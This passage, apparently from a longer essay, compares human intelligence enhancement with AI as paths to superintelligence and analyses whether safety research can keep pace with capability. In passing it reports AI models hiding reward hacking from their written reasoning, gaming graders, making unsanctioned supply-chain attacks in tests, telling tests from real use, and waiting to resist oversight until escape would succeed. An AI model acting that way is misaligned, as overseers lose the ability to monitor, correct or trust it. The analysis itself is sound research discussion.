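Vinge suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an evolved one. He thought much of our deadly competitiveness might be unnecessary in the modern world, where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. His suggestion is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a guarantee of safety. But evolution also gave people parental love, friendship and guilt, and a machine without the competitive instincts might lack these as well. Today's AI systems also don't start from scratch, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people competing. A kinder machine is possible, as Vinge suggested, but developers may not build one.

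Michael Anissimov, a futurist who co-organized the Singularity Summit conference series, warned in an interview with Gizmodo (2016) that enhanced people deserve as much wariness as AI. They might have vast intellects but "merely human-level morality," and use their intelligence for selfish or even genocidal ends. He also thought that most changes to an organ as finely tuned as the brain would cause some kind of insanity, which the affected people might not recognize. Someone much smarter than everyone else might feel so isolated that they suffered an "empathy break" and became psychopathic.

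His medical worries apply mainly to brain implants and very large enhancements. Choosing among a couple's embryos doesn't disturb a working brain, and the available data on children with high genetic scores show no sign of the harm he describes. His point about morality is stronger, because a higher IQ doesn't guarantee better aims.

The other half of Anissimov's comparison is less convincing now. He considered AI potentially safer because its makers could give it lasting benevolent motives, provided that "it's programmed properly." But developers don't write the motives of current AI systems line by line. They train a system and then try to infer its motives from its behavior and from what they can read of its internal states. Anissimov compared flawed people with an ideal machine, whereas a fair comparison would use the machines developers know how to make, whose motives are much less certain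 than a person's.

Any mind might change its values as it grew. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind could have for its original self once it had become great enough. Growth doesn't have to make values worse, since most adults care about more people than they did at three. But no one can predict what a person would care about after becoming a thousand times more capable, and the person couldn't promise it in advance.

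Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by limiting enhancement to a little above the level of the greatest scientists. Their argument therefore supports making researchers smarter, but gives little support to turning people into superintelligences. *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* goes further, claiming that a biological superintelligence would avoid the alignment and control problems entirely. In a passage that a blog reposted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), Yudkowsky considered scanning people into computers and upgrading them until they were "super-smart." He was unsure whether AI or enhancement was safer, and objected to people who assumed it was enhancement.

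### Misaligned minds and powerful owners

An enhanced tyrant and a misaligned AI could both be disastrous, but for different reasons. The tyrant wants something people have often wanted before, and societies have laws, elections and armies to deal with such people. A misaligned AI could pursue a goal that nobody, including its makers, wanted, and this kind of misalignment is chiefly a problem with machines.

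Either route can concentrate power. Anissimov coined the word "Maximillian" for a leader who uses intelligence enhancement to make himself unassailable. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence could reach the same position without anyone becoming smarter. Solving alignment would not prevent this and could make it easier, because an AI that reliably obeyed its owner would carry out orders that human soldiers or officials might refuse. A ruler who relied on enhanced people would still have to keep them loyal.

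Enhancement also gives rivals more time to respond than AI does. A country that starts an embryo program five years after its neighbor will have a first generation five years younger. In AI, with a new model every six months, a five-year delay means falling ten models behind.

Inequality would grow in different ways too. Rich families would probably get enhancement first and could pass genetic advantages on to their children, so the gap would open and close slowly. Digital workers could change wages much faster. Sotala describes an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that employers would copy whichever digital mind accepted the lowest pay, until wages fell to about the cost of running the hardware. Hardware owners would gain, while people who live on wages would lose. Enhanced workers couldn't cause such a collapse, because each one takes about 20 years to raise and has to pay for food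 and a home.

### Implants linked to AI

A brain implant connected to an AI could belong in either column of the table. If it only lets someone type or move a cursor by thought, the person is using an ordinary AI through a different input device. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain quite well. They argue that even if an implant let one person control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million computers ten thousand times faster.

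A more advanced implant might send the AI's conclusions directly into the brain. The person would keep human motives, but might not be able to tell which ideas came from the AI. Someone who reads bad advice on a screen knows where it came from and can decide to ignore it. If the same advice felt like a hunch, a misaligned AI could steer a well-meaning person without having to persuade them. Turning off the implant would stop this, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and a brain that had adapted to the implant might work badly without it.

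An implant that only added connections between parts of one brain, as Tsvi has proposed, would be much closer to ordinary enhancement. It would add no separate system with its own motives, and surgeons couldn't copy the resulting person. Two patients with similar implants could therefore pose very different dangers, depending on whether an AI was doing part of the thinking.

### Emulations

A faithful brain emulation would have a person's motives but share nearly every other property in the table with AI. Mineault and colleagues see its resemblance to a person as an advantage, because people could reason about it much as they do about each other, and its failures might at least be human-like.

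But the human motives might not last. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a proposal to emulate particularly moral people, but cautions that an emulation may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities would be so different. Its owner could also change it deliberately. Sotala writes that an owner could keep an emulation productive by editing out boredom and fatigue, or by saving a copy while it was rested and motivated, then deleting each tired version and restarting from the saved copy. An owner who can make such edits might also learn to remove an emulation's doubts about an order.

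Emulations, like other software, can also be stolen. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favor developing brain emulation openly, but only if the computers that run it can be kept secure, because openness may otherwise be more dangerous. A thief who stole one emulated expert could run thousands of copies, while a kidnapper could not copy an enhanced scientist.

Less faithful models of the brain would lose even the advantage of human motives. *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* lists coarse software models of the brain alongside bioengineered brains, as if both avoided the alignment problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* instead warns that an AI only inspired by the brain could be less safe than an exact copy because it might lack the original's safeguards. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that no one can build a complete emulation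 without also producing partial ones that AI companies could use.

Checking an emulation's values raises an ethical problem more sharply than ordinary enhancement or present AI does. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To meet a safety requirement, the company secretly places her in virtual situations that set her values against the interests of humanity, and watches what she does. This is a sensible test if Emma is only software, but if she is conscious, the company is deceiving and confining a person who has done nothing wrong. The company can't warn her about the test, because she could then give the answers it wants.

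## The argument that capability outruns safety

Developers can retrain or delete an AI only while they control it, so they would need to know how to align a very capable system before they build one. Many people who worry about AI think the industry is heading for the opposite order. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Capability work pays well, and developers can quickly test whether it has succeeded.
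2. Safety work pays less, and its most important failures may appear only in very capable systems.
3. A failure in a very capable system may be irreversible.
4. Safety work therefore has to succeed before anyone builds such a system.
5. By default it will not, because capability work has more people, more money and faster feedback.

Developers get clearer feedback on capability than on safety. A team that wants a model to program better can give it a thousand programming problems and score its answers the same day. To judge whether the model has good goals, the team can only watch how it behaves, and a model with bad goals may behave well in every test the team thinks of.

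*IABIED Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a small 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game and always put the coin at the end of the level. The AI learned to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the AI had learned.

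The researchers found out by moving the coin, which carried no risk. For a superintelligence, the equivalent test might be its first real chance to escape human control, and nobody can safely run that experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects often appear only when it is too far away to repair.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), the journalist Jakub Kraus doubts that a failure would be irreversible. He points out that intelligence is not the same as power. A misaligned AI might fail to steal a copy of itself if its makers had good security, or to start a pandemic if biology labs did. He is right that this makes catastrophe less certain, but the third premise is only that a failure *may* be irreversible. Even a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing control would be a strong reason to want safety first.

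The last step of the argument is the weakest. Low pay and slow feedback make safety work slower than it could be, but it can still finish in time if there isn't much to do, or if dangerous capability is a long way off.

### A race between two finish times

Suppose that at today's pace, safety work needs another *Ts* years and dangerous capability is *Tc* years away. If safety work speeds up by a factor of *as* and capability work by a factor of *ac*, they will take *Ts*/*as* and *Tc*/*ac* years. Safety arrives first only if

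> *as* / *ac* > *Ts* / *Tc*

Nobody knows how long safety or dangerous capability will take, but suppose that at the current pace safety needs 10 years and dangerous capability needs 5. For safety to be ready first, safety work would have to speed up by more than twice the factor that capability work does.

| Scenario | Years until safety | Years until dangerous capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
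| Today's pace | 10 | 5 | capability, by 5 years |
| Both twice as fast | 5 | 2.5 | capability, by 2.5 years |
| Both ten times as fast | 1 | 0.5 | capability, by 6 months |
| Safety three times as fast, capability twice | 3.3 | 2.5 | capability, by 10 months |
| Safety three times as fast, capability unchanged | 3.3 | 5 | safety, by 20 months |
| Safety unchanged, capability at 40 percent of its pace | 10 | 12.5 | safety, by 2.5 years |

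Speeding up safety and capability research by the same factor never changes which finishes first, because both times shrink in the same proportion. A drug, a better school or an AI assistant that makes all researchers more productive therefore helps safety research finish first only if safety researchers gain more from it than capability researchers do.

If capability research now runs at about twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, safety research in this example would have to run more than four times as fast as before. The pace may differ between companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI has automated some parts of it. But the fastest company determines when dangerous capability arrives.

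Equal acceleration is also unlikely, because some safety work depends on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis. If every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But if technology had sped up tenfold and people had not, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

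The same thing could happen to safety work. Suppose two of its ten years go to things AI can't speed up, such as passing laws and watching how a new system behaves after its public release. If AI made everything else ten times faster, safety would take 2.8 years and dangerous capability would take half a year. Safety would then take more than five times as long as capability, instead of twice as long.

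The calculation treats safety as all or nothing, which is probably wrong, since partial success could prevent some disasters and not others. The two times may also depend on each other, because researchers might be unable to finish the safety work without studying systems that are already close to dangerous. If so, even a huge increase in safety funding today would leave some work until such systems exist, and how long developers wait at that point would matter most.

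### People, papers and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the most detailed count of safety researchers. It lists every organization known to its author and estimates each one's full-time staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The total is about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in related policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 300 and 100. Anthropic had about 40 of the technical researchers in the 2025 count, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

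These are educated guesses and probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the field might be 50 to 100 percent larger than the count. Many engineers also do some safety work without belonging to a safety team.

The growth rates matter more than the totals. Technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year, while a commenter estimated from other data that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent. At those rates, safety staff would grow 2.6-fold in five years and capability staff 3.7- to 5.4-fold. Computing power is growing much faster than either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At 21 percent a year, safety staff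 take more than three and a half years to double. Only a minority of the computing capacity is used for safety research.

Research papers and spending show the same imbalance, though these figures are older. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022, even after the number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety at the time, spent about $46 million on it. Companies worldwide invested around $189 billion in AI that year, according to Stanford's AI Index, about 4,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

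None of these ratios measures how many people AI safety needs. Newton worked out the law of gravitation on his own, while the Apollo program employed about 400,000 people. A commenter on the staff count gave rough figures for projects more like AI safety, with about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 3,000 for the Human Genome Project. By that standard, a field of 600 could grow to the right size within a few years. But the genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, and they could take as long as they needed. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

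The counts therefore support the claim that capability work attracts more people and money. They don't measure how many years of safety work remain, which determines whether safety work will finish before capability work does.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas. But both that article and AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) report that the industry failed on existential risk. No company scored above a D in that area in the previous edition.

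The overall ranking covers some issues that have little to do with whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. For example, the panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements." The grades for existential risk are more relevant. Several of these companies say they intend to build superintelligence, and the experts found no adequate plan for controlling it at any of them. The institute has a position in this debate, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but a company with a convincing plan would have good reason to publish it.

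More than 100 experts, chaired by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The report found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. Because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, the report described a dilemma for governments, which may choose the wrong measures if they act early or act too late if they wait for good evidence.

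### A test that took five months to build

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

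AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
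| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test shows how quickly a safety test can stop being useful. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, so AISI needs a harder one, which may take another five months. The test does not show what the public could do with these models, because AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

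Forecasts of AI's cyber ability have also been too low. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by almost 6.

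The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of models getting better at programming and more autonomous. This puts safety researchers at a disadvantage, because they have to guess which new dangers a generally better model will bring, while developers can improve the model without knowing.

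OpenAI did expand its testing of safeguards when it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical," the top level on its scale of cyber danger. This work came after the capability but before the public release. That is early enough for a danger the company can contain after noticing it, but the argument is about dangers that no one could contain by then.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

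Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change it so that it passes the tests but still doesn't work.

In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

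If the model also took 26 percent more shortcuts, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 at the start to about 46 out of 126. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was the likely cause.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. This supports the claim that safety failures are hard to test for, since the usual sign of the problem was disappearing as the problem grew. But the episode also supports the case for safety research. Google found the problem, told other developers, and cited the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It was able to find the problem because it could also spot shortcuts by examining the solutions. Developers will lose that check if models start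 producing solutions that people can't evaluate.

### Research that serves both purposes

The race calculation treats safety and capability work as separate, although they overlap. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as a safety method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model 100 times larger. Later that year, the method helped make ChatGPT a success.

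If this were true of all safety research, companies would pay for it anyway and safety would not fall behind capability. Customers do want models that follow instructions and don't make things up. But they pay for good behavior they can see, and the argument concerns behavior in situations that nobody has yet been able to test. A company gets little reward for showing that its model would remain loyal if it could seize power.

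In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose almost automatically as models improved. Capability work solves the problems those benchmarks measure without separate safety research. On other measures, more capable models did worse. For instance, they contained more knowledge that would help someone make weapons. Counting all research with "safety" in its title would therefore overstate the effort going into problems that capability work leaves unsolved or makes worse.

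### Better-behaved models

Some current models behave better than their predecessors, which could mean that alignment is proving easier than people feared. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when Google tested whether it would, though in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for "respecting task boundaries."

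Outside tests of Astra were less encouraging. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on. The two assessments can both be right, since a model could be more careful with ordinary requests and still take unsanctioned actions more often than its predecessors when it works alone on a long, difficult task. Companies are now handing this second kind of work over to AI.

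Good behavior is still some evidence of good goals, especially if it lasts as models take on more varied work. The AI in the coin game behaved perfectly until the coin moved, but researchers had trained it only with the coin in one place. Commercial models handle varied requests from millions of people, which gives their faults many more chances to show. The evidence is weakest for situations no current model can get into, such as a realistic opportunity to take control.

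### AI as a safety researcher

Kraus thinks the possibility of using AI to speed up alignment research is perhaps the most important reason for optimism. It could also end the shortage of safety researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human research effort. If a company assigned even a tenth of its automated researchers to safety, the number of human specialists would soon stop being the main limit. The company would still have to choose to use its chips for safety research instead of capability work or paying customers.

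Kraus sets out several replies from Yudkowsky and Soares. They agree that AI could help people understand what goes on inside a model, but point out that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right.

The last claim is too strong. People can check many smaller results, such as whether a new lie detector catches lies that researchers have planted in a model. Google's comparison of two training runs was one such check. But no one can yet test a method for aligning a superintelligence on an actual superintelligence. A persuasive wrong answer could also do more harm than no answer. Epoch AI found that current models prefer their own output to better human work, a particularly bad fault in a safety researcher.

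AI also helps most with work that computers can grade automatically, and capability research has more of this work than safety research does. So AI will probably speed up capability more than safety, at least in the early stages. In the race example, that makes things worse even though safety researchers get more done than before.

Developers could instead use today's models to make the next ones safe, and repeat this with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system too weak to kill everyone differs from one that could, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Kraus answers that they never explain why they expect such a sharp difference. If abilities grow gradually, each model should be similar enough to the last for most lessons to carry over. In its 2025 safety plan, the subject of the commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Google similarly assumes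 that there will be no large, sudden jumps in capability without correspondingly large increases in computing power and research.

Gradual progress doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model's behavior could change suddenly even if its abilities grew gradually. A prisoner who files a little off a bar every night gets steadily closer to freedom, but behaves like every other prisoner until the bar gives way. Similarly, a misaligned AI might have no reason to resist until it was likely to succeed. Kraus suggests having cheap, simpler models watch the stronger ones for signs of scheming. That would help most if the simpler models were too weak to join the scheming but still good enough to notice it.

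Step-by-step safety work also takes time. Researchers can study one model before the next arrives if they have six months, but not if they have six weeks. The method therefore works best if someone keeps capability growth slow enough for the checks to be finished, and if the argument is right, companies won't do this by default.

### The doomed rock climber

Three philosophers have argued that safety work could make matters worse even if it succeeds at first. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

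1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

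Most supporters of safety work would reject the first premise, because they hope to prevent a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this is unlikely for three reasons. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Second, it has to be nearly perfect, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Third, using AI to improve safety might let it keep up with the danger on average, but the danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

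A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI advances through at most ten levels of power, with the same chance of failure at each. The first failure ends its progress and does one unit of harm at level 1, two at level 2, and so on.

| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of passing all ten levels safely | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.4 |
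| 10% | 35% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5 |

Safety measures that cut the chance of failure from 50 to 20 percent raise the expected harm, as the philosophers predict. Measures that cut the chance to 5 percent leave the expected harm about the same, and only measures that cut it further reduce the expected harm. If the harm doubled at every level, even cutting the chance to 1 percent would nearly double the expected harm, and safety measures would help only if they cut the chance below about half a percent.

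So the argument is right about mediocre safety measures, provided that a failure ends the climb. But a climber who breaks an ankle can recover and try again, and so could an AI company. If developers carried on after a small disaster, withholding safety measures would have led to thousands of deaths without preventing the larger disaster. The argument works only if the first failure frightens people into stopping or they learn from it how to continue safely. Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning from failure as an objection, because people might learn more from a worse first failure. However, their own conclusion depends on people learning enough from a smaller one.

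The argument also applies only to safety measures that help AI become more capable. Training that makes a model pleasant and reliable enough to sell may speed up AI development, because the sales pay for a more powerful successor. Other measures, such as vaccine stockpiles and power stations that can run without the internet, would limit the harm from a failure at any level of capability without helping anyone build a more powerful AI.

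## Would smarter people make advanced AI safer?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could align a superintelligence before someone builds one, and they don't trust AI to do it. They would rather stop the race to build one and make the researchers smarter. Their plan depends on what enhanced people choose to work on and whether they grow up in time.

### Stop AI first, then enhance the researchers

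On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the steps in this order:

1. The world shuts down frontier AI development, which means closing the companies that do it.
2. Biologists enhance a large number of researchers to a step or two beyond Einstein.
3. These researchers spend years or decades on alignment.
4. Only then does anyone build a superintelligence.

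They insist that AI development stop first. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development" because even researchers much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want humanity to explore other options. Someone who dislikes human enhancement can still support shutting down AI, and argue about enhancement once the danger has passed.

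Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers mainly because people are bad at telling when they are wrong. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were close to making gold. In most fields such mistakes do limited harm because experiments eventually expose them, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, by thinking hard. They hope that people slightly smarter than him would catch themselves rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

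Einstein is a mixed example, because he also spent roughly his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Despite his ability, he did not reliably recognize when he was on the wrong track. The plan depends on greater intelligence also making people better judges of their own ideas.

Enhanced people might help even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that designing treaties, institutions and professional rules is hard intellectual work too, and that smarter people would be more likely to do it well.

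The plan is a change of mind for Yudkowsky, who was previously unsure whether AI or enhancement was safer. A halt would remove the main drawback of Bostrom's older proposal to enhance people first, because enhanced people could then improve AI oversight without bringing the danger closer.

### The reversal test

Tsvi has made the most detailed arguments about whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AI. He makes the case for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), and his shortest argument borrows a test from *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord.

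People often prefer the way things are merely because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60 percent wanted to keep it and 6 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58 percent wanted to keep it and 6 percent preferred the more reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

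The test is meant to expose this bias. Someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad overall should also consider whether lowering it would be bad. If so, the present level must be a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few levels can be local optima, so anyone who thinks humanity is at one should explain why.

One possible explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer that the disruption would be temporary and the benefit permanent. They imagine that a poison causing mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become smarter than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this. If the smarter society is worth having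 in that case, it should also be worth having in a world where nobody was poisoned.

Tsvi applies the test to existential risk. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and he thinks it implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest. He concludes that more intelligence would probably lower the risk.

Bostrom and Ord asked about the overall consequences of changing human intelligence, and hardly anyone thinks a less intelligent world would be better overall. But it might be safer from advanced AI, because it would build superintelligence later and give governments more years to prepare. A critic of cognitive enhancement can believe this and still oppose making people less intelligent, since that would mean fewer cures and more poverty. The critic doesn't need to claim that the present level of intelligence is optimal for anything.

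*HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi's list of reasons why enhancement might increase the risk, contains another reply to the test. A rapid rise or fall in intelligence could weaken laws and customs, which have adapted to people as they are. The answer that a transition does harm only once doesn't help much here, because a superintelligence built during a chaotic transition could do permanent damage.

The test is also least informative about the large enhancements in the plan. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

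### More ideas, more wealth and clearer warnings

Tsvi also argues that extra brainpower helps good outcomes more than bad ones, because good outcomes need more ideas. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc takes less understanding than building one that benefits people. He thinks extra brainpower is especially helpful when the first attempt has to succeed.

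Safe AI probably needs more ideas than dangerous AI, but that doesn't mean smarter people would make AI safer. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 ideas away and safe AI is 30 ideas away. If smarter people have ideas three times as fast, they still reach dangerous AI first. The extra ideas help only if more of them go into safety, or if something else holds back the people building dangerous AI.

He also expects abundance to weaken the motive to build AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing aging, people would have less reason to risk building a superintelligence, and companies couldn't use those cures to justify it. A richer society could also afford to watch AI developers more closely. Tsvi suspects that some clever children end up in AI because they were bored at school or bullied by other children, and that a society with more room for such children would produce fewer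 reckless researchers. His guess at how common this is ranges from 4 to 40 percent.

Abundance would weaken the public argument for AI, which is that it would bring benefits such as cures. But companies also build AI to make money and beat their rivals, and more cures wouldn't change that. History is not encouraging about whether wealth makes societies aim at better things. Tsvi cites centuries of improvement in health, leisure and welfare as evidence that it does, but people developed nuclear weapons in that time, and the richest countries now spend the most on AI.

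Tsvi's last argument is that smarter people would see the danger sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth well can see the first thousand cases of a new disease and know to be afraid. He admits that even very clever people can fool themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. If you know that a needle has just been in someone with HIV, you can't easily talk yourself into letting it touch you. An AI researcher who understood misalignment equally well might feel the same about training the next model. Researchers can also now dismiss their critics for not understanding AI, which would be harder if those critics included thousands of people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were.

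### Why enhancement might raise the risk

Tsvi doesn't believe every argument in his second essay, but several of them are strong. He divides capability research into "Red," which scales up proven methods with huge data centers and large budgets, and "Blue," which looks for new methods and can be done with an ordinary computer and a good idea.

Blue research would gain most from enhancement because it is limited more by ideas than by money. It is also the hardest kind to restrict, because an inspector can find a data center by its electricity use but can't find someone thinking about learning algorithms at home. Red research would gain less directly, but it has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Its leaders might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them.

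The same talent would help alignment less than it would help capability work. In capability work, thousands of people can try different ideas at once, quickly see which ones work, and combine them. Tsvi compares alignment to the P versus NP problem, a famous question in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of approaches to it cannot succeed, and a newcomer who hasn't learned why will probably waste years on one of them. If alignment is like this, a hundred more researchers can't simply split the work among themselves, because each has to understand most of the problem first.

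Tsvi thinks alignment needs a few extremely able people, while capability research can also use many moderately able ones. Because of the shape of the bell curve, a small gain for everyone multiplies the number of extremely able people far more than the number of moderately able ones. Small, widespread enhancements may therefore not be the most dangerous kind, although Tsvi's view would seem to imply that they are.

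Regulation might benefit least from smarter people. Someone has to explain the danger to voters and officials, who need time to think about it and have other concerns. New ideas don't speed this up much, and most of the officials would have been born too early for genetic enhancement. Tsvi compares the result to tax evasion and piracy, where enforcement can fail once rule-breakers get far enough ahead. Enhancement could also start political fights within or between countries and distract governments from AI.

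Finally, enhancement could raise IQ without raising wisdom. Tsvi imagines a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength. The child would do little damage with an adult's self-control as well, but the results would be disastrous without it. John von Neumann, one of the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope to surpass through enhancement, had perhaps the quickest mathematical mind of his century, yet he favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

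In his first essay, Tsvi answers that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, which more brainpower should help with. That is plausible up to a point, but nobody has a good test of wisdom. Geneticists can select only for what they can measure, so they would be relying on wisdom to increase with IQ.

### The race with enhanced researchers

In a simple race between safety and capability work, if enhancement speeds up both by the same factor, the order in which they finish stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan avoids this problem because it halts only capability work. Under that plan, the benefit of enhancement depends on how long the safety work would take without it.

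Suppose dangerous capability is 5 years of work away and enhanced researchers start in year 30. From then on, they speed up whatever they work on.

| Scenario | Safety ready | Dangerous capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of safety work, no halt | year 10 | year 5 | capability, by 5 years |
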